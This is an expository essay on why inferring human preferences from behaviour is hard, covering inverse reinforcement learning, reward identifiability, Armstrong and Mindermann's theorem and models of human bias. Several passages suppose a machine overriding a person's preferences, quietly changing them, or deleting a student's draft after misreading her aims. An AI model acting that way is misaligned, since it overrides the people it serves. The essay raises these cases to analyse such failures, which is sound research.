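Inferring preferences is hard partly because people's actions don't always reflect them. In Russell's standard example, a chess player makes a move that leads to defeat. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, Russell says, a machine has to account for how human minds actually work. People also cope with their mental limits by committing to large goals and breaking them into smaller ones. Someone writing an essay decides to draft the introduction, then chooses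 words, then presses keys, without ever comparing all possible essays. To interpret a keystroke, a machine probably needs to know which smaller and larger goals it serves.

Other problems would remain even if machines could infer preferences perfectly from behaviour. Russell asks how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and what to do about people who want others to suffer or who mainly want to be better off than their neighbours. He tentatively suggests a test for evil preferences, borrowed from Kant. By this test, a reward function that gives no weight to other people's well-being is inconsistent, in the sense that nobody would get much reward if everyone had it. He also grants that preferences change with experience, and that a machine might quietly change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

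Russell expects economic incentives to favour safe designs, since one bad failure could damage a whole industry, but he is less hopeful about enforcement. Somebody could deliberately build an unsafe system, and society has a poor record of controlling malicious software. He also worries that even well-designed machines might leave people enfeebled, if people hand over running their civilisation and get out of the habit of making an effort. The machines might offer to help less, but people may prefer to build ones that help a little more than is good for them.

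Russell's proposal doesn't require a machine to learn people's preferences completely. In his earlier essay, he allows that the machine may never be fully certain what people value. The robot in the garage can be useful to its owner while it is still unsure about the boxes, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to leave the off switch alone.

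## The argument that behaviour cannot reveal preferences

Russell's machine can work with uncertainty about what people want, but observing them has to reduce that uncertainty. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. How far behaviour can identify a person's reward function depends on what the observer may assume about the person's rationality. If the person is rational, or errs only at random, some reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, but researchers know several ways to tell them apart. If the person's rationality is unknown, behaviour rules out no reward function.

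### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

An observer with unlimited data can learn a person's whole policy, because as the person meets the same situations again and again, the share of times they take each action settles towards a fixed probability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts with the policy already known, so any remaining ambiguity about the person's preferences doesn't come from a small sample.

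Some of that ambiguity is harmless. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards changes only their zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for utility. Other ambiguities concern what the person wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from place A to place B. The person may like B or dislike A, and a helper would need to know which before suggesting place C.

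Ng and others described a general way to construct such cases in 1999, called potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the altered reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as

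$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole course of action, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, which is the same whatever the person does.

Suppose a commuter can walk from home to the office directly or via a café. These three places are the states, and the discount factor is 0.5. The café has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

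| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |
| Café to office | 4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Home to office | 3 | 3 |

The café route is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ under the original rewards and $7 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 4$ under the shaped ones. The direct route is worth 3 under both. The café route is therefore better by 1 in both cases, so the commuter stops for coffee, and a Boltzmann-rational commuter would choose the café with the same probability under either set of rewards. But she enjoys the walk from the café to the office under the original rewards and hates it under the shaped ones.

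A machine that only recommends routes in this town can use either column. But the choice matters if roadworks divert everyone who takes the café road straight to the office. If the machine has attached its rewards to states and actions, taking the café road is worth 2 by the original column and 7 by the shaped one. It therefore recommends the direct route, worth 3, with the original rewards, but the café road with the shaped ones, even though five of those seven points stood for the prospect of being at the café. Attaching rewards to destinations as well wouldn't solve the problem, because the observer has never seen that road end at the office, and a reward for a transition that never happens can take any value without affecting behaviour.

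Rawat and Rust give the general result that two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. They worry that a self-driving car with rewards learned from city traffic may drive well in the city but badly in the country if its designers failed to separate what drivers want from how city traffic responds.

Cao and colleagues worked out how large the family of matching reward functions is. Their person chooses by the Boltzmann rule and allows for the randomness of her own later choices. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, which they take as known, $\bar\pi$ for her policy and $T$ for the transition probabilities. Then for any function $v$ that gives a value to each state, the reward function

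$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \bar\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and $v$ is the value she places on being in each state. The observer can pick $v$ freely. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. In a world of three states with two actions in each, the observer learns three numbers and needs six.

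Setting $v$ to zero makes the reward for each action proportional to the logarithm of its probability. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly because it assumes that people like whatever they do. It implies, for example, that a patient who sits through dental treatment enjoys it. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make a similar assumption, that the person cares only about the immediate step.

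A person who never errs reveals even less, because her choices show which action is best in each situation but not by how much. When someone makes random mistakes, their frequency is evidence of how large the difference is.

### What removes the ambiguity

Observing the same preferences under different conditions helps show which column of rewards is right. Suppose a second commuter has the same tastes but more patience, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, the café route is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$ to her, so she would take it. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth $7 + 0.9 \times (-6) = 1.6$, so she would walk straight to the office.

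Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping, as the requirement that only trivial potentials fit both environments at once. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test. Two environments with $n$ states leave $2n$ unknown values, and the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if the equations connecting these values have rank $2n-1$.

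An experimenter can also design the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner who watches someone in one maze after another. If the learner can build any maze, a few are enough to remove this kind of ambiguity. If the choice is limited, a simple rule that picks the most informative maze each time does nearly as well as possible. This method is better suited to a laboratory than to everyday life, because nobody can repeatedly change a person's job, family and city to find out what they value.

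Economists usually have to work with the data they have, so they add assumptions. One is that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. This leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice probabilities, so the unknown rewards can be calculated. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero and calculated the value of reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions may be too.

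Economists also tend to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities. An observer who knows the reward can instead infer those beliefs from behaviour. Rust and others did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that servers want to win the game, inferred what servers believed about the effect of aiming in each direction, and attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

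Restricting the form of the reward function can also work. If the reward depends only on the state, and actions have predictable effects, one algorithm provably separates the reward from the shaping term, again up to a constant. Its inventors tested it on a simulated four-legged ant and disabled two of the legs after training. According to Rawat and Rust, an ant trained by a method that doesn't separate the two failed completely, while the ant with the separated reward learned to crawl.

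Simplicity can also guide the choice. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. Citing Occam's razor, they select the reward function that changes least often, and they report that the rewards they recover in grid worlds transfer better than those from existing methods. They fix in advance how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, so they use simplicity only to choose among rewards.

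How much of this an observer needs depends on the purpose. Skalse and colleagues, who include Russell, treat a source of data and its intended use as two functions of the true reward function. The data are sufficient for that use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result. The commuter's choices are sufficient for recommending a route in the old town, but not after the roadworks. Economists have also found classes of predictions that are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices.

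Even if we know someone's reward function, we may not be able to predict what they will do in a new setting, because their behaviour also depends on their beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what an observer can predict after seeing an agent's choices, their consequences and the resulting utility. The paper's agents are AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets two conditions. The agent must take whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that model must correctly predict the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watched it.

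In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. It then has to treat new patients who take another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a set level. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the agent's past choices fit models in which it expects the second treatment to do up to 0.8 better than the first for the new patients, and models in which it expects the second to do up to 0.4 worse. So the observer can't rule out either choice.

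Seeing the agent in further environments narrows the range. The range is as wide as possible, from −1 to 1, if the observer knows that something has changed but not how, or if the observer can't see the agent's utility and assumes nothing about it. A partial assumption about the utility narrows it. For example, if a good reading on a visible measure of health means a good outcome by the agent's hidden standard at least 90 percent of the time, the range is no wider than −0.64 to 0.82.

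### When rationality is unknown

All these results rest on a known link between preferences and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat that link as something the observer has to infer. They call it a planner, $p$. A planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, carelessness and bias. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if

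$$p(R) = \pi$$

The argument assumes that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Such an observer can already predict every action, so watching for longer would provide no new information.

In Russell's example, a chess player makes a move that leads to defeat. She may want to win but be playing badly, she may want to lose and be choosing her moves well for that purpose, or she may not care about the result and be moving pieces out of habit. Each explanation combines an aim with a planner and can account for every move she made.

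Suppose an observer gives the three explanations prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If all three predict her moves with certainty, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by 1 and leaves it unchanged. A thousand more games wouldn't change the probabilities either, provided each explanation also predicts those moves with certainty. Her conduct away from the board wouldn't help. If she hires a coach and looks miserable after each defeat, the observer can add to the second explanation that she conceals her aim well. If the observer finds this far-fetched, that judgement comes from the prior.

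Armstrong and Mindermann's general result, Theorem 1, is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. The proof simply takes $p$ to be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward function, and it restricts the planner very little, since it rules out only planners that produce $\pi$ for no reward function.

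This is why new environments, which settled the case of the commuter, don't settle this one. There the observer knew that both commuters planned rationally and could attribute a difference in their routes to their patience. An observer who doesn't know the planner can attribute any change in behaviour to a change in the kind of mistake the person makes. In terms of probability, the likelihood of the policy given a reward function is

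$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here the person's behaviour is what is, and the reward function says what ought to be.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward function

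A machine that can't identify the reward function might still hope to find a safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and others to show how little it can guarantee. The regret of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the gap between the best achievable value and the value that $\pi$ achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 remains possible, then for any policy the machine might follow,

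$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi', R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)(s)$$

The right side is half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The half arises because the reward functions include opposites. Let $R_0$ be the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and let $M$ be that gap. Under $R_0$, the machine's policy falls short of the best policy by some amount. Under $-R_0$, the worst policy becomes the best, and the machine's policy falls short of it by the rest of $M$. The two shortfalls add up to $M$, so at least one is $M/2$ or more.

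Suppose a machine can decide the result of the chess player's next game. A result she wants is worth 1, the opposite result is worth −1 and a draw is worth 0. If the machine makes her win and she wanted to lose, the regret is 2. If it arranges a draw, the regret is 1 whichever result she wanted. The draw is the most cautious choice, and its regret is still half the maximum. This is a worst-case result, so a machine with good reason to think she wants to win can expect to do much better. But Theorem 1 implies that this reason can't come from her behaviour alone.

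### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorem 1 belongs to a family of "no free lunch" theorems, which show that learning is impossible without assumptions. The usual remedy is to give simpler hypotheses higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. They then construct three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

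- $(p_\pi, 0)$: every reward is zero, and the planner produces the policy regardless. This is the chess player who moves out of habit.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: the reward is 1 for whatever action the person actually takes and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this reading, she wants to make exactly the moves she makes and is perfectly rational.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: the reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She dislikes each of her moves and always does what she dislikes most.

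A machine that inferred the first pair would have no reason to help her. One that inferred the second would help her repeat her blunders, and one that inferred the third would try to stop her from making any of her usual moves, good or bad.

These degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest pair compatible with the policy. Suppose we have a program for the true planner and reward function. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For instance, the reward function $R_\pi$ only has to check whether an action matches the policy. So each degenerate pair needs at most a few more instructions than the true pair, and the same holds if we start from the simplest compatible pair.

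A further result concerns opposites. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that it treats every reward function as its reverse. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the pair $(-p, -R)$ is compatible whenever $(p, R)$ is. It takes only two extra minus signs to write down. If the truth is that the chess player wants to win and plays badly, a reversed explanation of about the same length says that she wants to lose, and it predicts the same moves.

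Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how far each decision departs from what the person wants. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to give the size of this bias for chocolate and for wine, and explain why the two differ. The policy doesn't contain this information in a usable form, since people disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Psychologists have found such disagreement between Americans and Indians, among people given the same problem about gambles, and within one person before and after hearing an argument.

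If the true pair is longer than other compatible pairs, a simplicity prior favours those wrong pairs over it. Under the usual version, each additional binary digit in a program's length halves its prior probability, so a pair that is 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less probable. Observing behaviour cannot change that ratio, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

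Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Measuring running time as well as length does not penalise the habit explanation, since it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pairs, and limiting that of the reward function alone favours the zero reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails, because using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest can divide the complexity in any proportion.

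### How much the simplicity results prove

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes an enormous program. They exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if the operations in their constructions, such as reversing a planner, add at most a small constant $c$ to the program's length. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But choosing a language that favours the true pair would require already knowing that pair, so the choice doesn't help an observer who has only behaviour to learn from.

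The constant matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. If $c$ is 20 bits, a reasonable language may still favour either the true pair or its reverse by a factor of a million. The theorem removes any general reason to expect the simpler explanation to be the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their simplicity results as "semi-formal", and some parts of the argument are better supported than others. Theorem 1 and the regret bound have proofs, as do the claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs, given the definition of a reasonable language. The claim that the true pair is far more complicated is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule that separates people's aims from their errors. They can't state it formally, because a formal definition of a reasonable pair would already solve most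 of the problem. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the reversed pair alone is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems describe a person only as a policy. Two people who would act identically in every situation count as the same, whatever goes on in their heads. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this in an appendix, using an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet.

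Perhaps Alice matches the bet because she wants the money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who sees only this action can't tell which one she has, but the programs that would produce the action differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches if it is below one half.

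So an observer who can look inside may learn something that the policy doesn't show. The example works because the programs have variables with names like "cards" and "behaviour", and the reader trusts that these names are accurate. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist looking for its reward function would have to decide which activity represents a goal, which a belief and which a habit. Brain data could therefore narrow the possibilities a great deal, but only with an assumption about what makes something a goal.

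Some researchers explain biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved. This might supply that assumption, because apparent errors would become evidence about human goals. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult to carry out, and that it works only if people's goals are roughly the goals attributed to evolution, such as reproduction. They deny this. For example, someone who uses contraception to avoid reproducing isn't failing at what she wants.

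### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a person's aim, or as an error in pursuing it. In the chess example, one could be that people usually want to win the games they enter, and another that someone who groans after a move probably regrets it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of these, combined with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

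Russell's answer to the chess problem is that the machine must account for how human minds actually work. This can help, and psychologists have built models of particular biases for the purpose. But a psychologist who says that a player overlooked a threat has already assumed that the player wanted to avoid it. This assumption is very safe, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to doubt it, only a reason why the designers have to supply it themselves.

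Russell would keep machines from changing people's preferences by counting only the original ones, and this also requires a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can override a person, so that she efficiently pursues some easily satisfied goal from then on. The hypothesis that the machine has overridden what she wants predicts the same behaviour as the hypothesis that the easy goal is what she wants in those circumstances.

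Suppose the machine gives the second hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. Leaving the person alone is worth 5 on either hypothesis. Overriding her is worth 20 if the easy goal counts and 4 if it doesn't. The expected value of overriding her is

$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$$

and the machine goes ahead. More observation won't reduce the 0.1. Only a rule about which preferences count as hers can do that, and the rule has to come from the designers. An irrational person is in even greater danger, since the machine could improve her results by taking over her decisions and pursuing her true goals more competently than she does.

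### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers of language studied a similar problem before inverse reinforcement learning existed. In 1973, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. If the speaker utters a word as a horse goes by, the word may mean "horse", or it may mean "cow" and the speaker has mistaken the horse for a cow. The interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and an error about one can hide an error about the other, just as a wrong guess about a person's aims can be offset by a wrong guess about how they plan. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

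In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows much more than a person's behaviour. The interpreter has all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, but still needs principles to get from these facts to Karl's beliefs and desires. One principle is that Karl should mostly believe and want what would make sense for someone with his history. So, as in the poker example, even full access to what happens inside a person's head doesn't remove the need for assumptions.

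The principles can give different answers about the chess player. An interpreter who tries only to make her as rational as possible will decide that she wanted to lose, since every blunder would then have helped her get what she wanted. Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, also from 1973, interpreters should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires they suppose they would have in that person's circumstances. Most people who imagine themselves at the board, tired and facing a stronger opponent, will conclude that she wanted to win and missed something, which is more believable.

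Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation might remain, and likened the differences between them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison suits reward functions that differ only in scale, but not the chess player, because a machine that helps her win and a machine that helps her lose will do opposite things.

The principle of humanity also works best between people who are alike. Even human interpreters misjudge strangers from other cultures, though they can ask what they themselves would want in the stranger's place. A machine's designers have to supply a substitute for that question, whether from psychologists' models of error or from the human judgements that language models learn from text.

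## The reply that human error can be modelled

Many researchers accept that behaviour alone can't separate aims from errors, but don't see this as a reason to abandon the approach. Psychologists know a good deal about how people go wrong, such as by putting things off, overrating their chances, sticking to habits and underestimating how long work will take. On this view, designers who build these regularities into their model of the human need only describe the human planner well enough, rather than consider every possible one.

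Whether this reply answers Armstrong and Mindermann depends on whether the assumptions designers add are normative or empirical. An empirical assumption is one that evidence could show to be false without anyone first deciding what the person wants. Most methods that model human error use both kinds, and the normative assumptions are usually harder to spot.

### Inferring aims and errors together

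Let $R$ be a reward function and $b$ a description of the person's biases, such as how impatient she is. The machine infers both at once from the behaviour $D$:

$$P(R, b \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R, b)\,P(R)\,P(b)$$

The model sums over $b$ to get the probability of a reward function alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's planners would fit the same formula, but here $b$ ranges over a few biases of known form, which excludes the explanation that the person likes losing and is good at it.

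*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer knows that people usually underestimate how long work takes, they can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. But assuming the wrong bias can do harm. A machine that attributed the student's late nights to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student has to write it again.

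### The doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, jointly modelled two failings, false beliefs and temptation. They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value and $k$ measures impatience. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100. An ordinary Markov decision process has a constant discount factor, which never produces such a reversal.

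Their example is a small town on a grid, with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest road, but goes into one of the branches on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

For example, suppose $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a café meal is worth 14. The nearer branch is 3 steps from the start and the café is 6. The other branch is on the way to the café, 2 steps before it.

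| Where Alice is | Nearest doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5 | 14/(1 + 6) = 2 |
| At the door of the branch on her road | 6 | 14/(1 + 2) = 4.7 |

Alice is naive, meaning that she plans as if she will later value her options the way she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees that she would give in, so she takes an 8-step road that avoids the shop. At the start, the café reached by that road is worth 14/9 to her, or about 1.56, which is still more than 1.5.

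An observer can also use this model to infer Alice's preferences from her behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that Alice is naive, that $k$ is 1, that she never chooses at random and that a doughnut is worth 6 to her. Then the café meal must be worth between 10.5 and 18 to her. Below 10.5 she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and above 18 she would have walked past the other branch. So her trip is evidence that she values the café meal more than a doughnut, even though it ended in a doughnut shop.

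The actual program starts with none of this information. Each of its hypotheses specifies the person's utilities, her beliefs about which shops are open, her impatience, how randomly she chooses, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or not a hyperbolic discounter. Several explanations can fit the same walk. If a noodle shop on Beth's road is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. Her route is evidence of how much she likes noodles only if she believed the shop was open.

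Evans and colleagues also gave the program data on three outings by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and took the long detour to the café once. The program put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as random.

The walker is invented, so there is no true answer to compare the model's explanations with, and the researchers compared them with human judgments instead. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier days rated several explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people who had not seen those earlier choices wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and these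 three kinds of explanation also ranked highest in the model.

For the three outings, 54 percent of 50 judges thought the walker preferred the café. This result supports the model less than its closeness to 0.59 suggests. If each judge answered once, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 points, twice what the paper gives, and an even split lies within either margin. The share of people who reach a conclusion also doesn't measure how confident any one observer is in it. Still, many judges clearly did more than count meals, since counting would have favoured doughnuts two to one. Evans and colleagues want future work to use a better standard than human judgement.

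The assumption that people discount hyperbolically is empirical, because anyone can test it by offering people money at different delays. But the program also makes a normative assumption when it takes Alice's undiscounted utilities as her preferences and treats the pull of the doughnut as a distortion. This seems right for the paper's other example, a daily smoker who wishes to quit. Someone could still reply that Alice knows best what she wants when she is standing at the door, and the discounting formula predicts the same behavior whichever view is correct.

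### Errors that repeat

Evans and colleagues had to specify the bias in advance. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) assumes much less about its form, mainly that people tend to repeat their behaviour. In the paper's example, a man can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but he takes route A four days in a row. An observer who already knows his reward function and uses the Boltzmann rule will still predict route B on the fifth day, because the rule treats each day's error as independent of the others.

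Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. The man draws one policy and keeps it, so his past errors help to predict his future ones. Suppose he has one of two habits, taking either A or B nine days in ten, and the A habit starts with a probability of 0.12. Each day on route A multiplies the odds on that habit by 9. After four days the odds are nearly 900 to 1, and the observer expects him to take A on the fifth day with a probability of 0.90.

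They tested the idea in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Their model predicted real players far better than the Boltzmann rule did. It did about as well as a model trained to imitate people, but needed far less human data. It also adapted to a player within a round of less than three minutes. An AI player that used the model cooperated better than one that used the Boltzmann rule, though only with a simulated human.

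Psychologists have good evidence that people are consistent in this way, and it can be checked without knowing what people want. In the *Overcooked* experiments, however, the researchers supplied the reward function, since the players are there to deliver soup. If the reward function is unknown, the man may take route A out of habit or because he likes the trees along the way. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will also improve the inference of rewards, but their experiments only test its use in predicting people's behaviour and cooperating with them.

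### Learning the errors from data

A designer who distrusts any list of biases might let the machine learn the biases along with the preferences. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that can represent many ways of planning. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't work without assumptions, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the person's goals in some of the tasks are known.

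Their test used twelve simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One walker planned perfectly. Five had a bias, such as temptation, short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each method inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then calculated what percentage of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

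| What the method assumed about the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 80 |
| Unknown bias, close to optimal | 85 to 86 |
| Unknown bias, some rewards known | 90 |
| Unknown bias, nothing further | −4 to 3 |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with a further assumption. Without that assumption, the inferred rewards were useless. Yet one of the methods that failed in this way was the best at predicting moves. After the researchers rearranged the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 60 to 64 percent for the other neural-network methods. This is a practical case of what the theorem describes, in which a method predicts behaviour well but is wrong about what the walker wants.

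Using a neural network also made the inference less accurate. For the perfect planner, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1 percent of the maximum, while the two learning methods recovered about 87 and 86 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of its flexibility, and recommend combining data with knowledge of particular biases. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation did very well on walkers without noise, even biased ones, but it recovered only 8.7 percent for the walker with purely random errors and averaged 72 percent over all twelve walkers.

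Whether people plan alike in similar tasks is an empirical question, and the answer may often be no, since people use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. The assumption that people plan close to optimally is normative, since it is meant to rule out the reversed explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption that rewards are known is also normative, because somebody has to say what the walker wanted.

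### Limiting the errors without describing them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, leave open how people err and ask only how badly. They observe several people, none of whom needs to be good at the task. For each person $k$, the designers declare a number $\epsilon_k$, the most by which that person's policy $\pi_k$ can fall short of the best one. A reward function stays on the list of candidates, called the feasible reward set, if

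$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_k, R) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k$$

with regret averaged over starting points and all reward functions on one scale. Another person can only shorten the list.

If the declared limits are correct, the true reward function always stays on the list. Kim and colleagues prove that in two cases the list narrows towards the reward functions that fit an ideal performer. In the first, some mixture of the observed people comes close to ideal behaviour. In the second, nobody needs to come close, but for every badly wrong reward function, at least one person's limit must exclude it.

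They tested this second case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each simulated person knew about one portal and otherwise walked the ordinary way. The researchers measured how far ideal behaviour falls short under the inferred rewards, so lower is better. As the number of people rose from one to twenty, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give higher rewards to whatever people do often, and nineteen of the twenty people walked past any given portal.

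A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the others. The trained model rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues call the approach model-free because it contains no formula for choice probabilities, but the declared limits still link preferences to behaviour. The limits are normative, since measuring how far a person falls short requires knowing what she was trying to achieve. In the grid experiment, the researchers knew the true rewards and set every limit at 0.1. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, which also requires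 a standard of good performance.

The list also always contains a reward function that values everything equally. To avoid choosing it, Kim and colleagues pick the candidate that rates the observed people's behaviour furthest above some baseline behaviour. They have to assume that the baseline is much worse.

### Why hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

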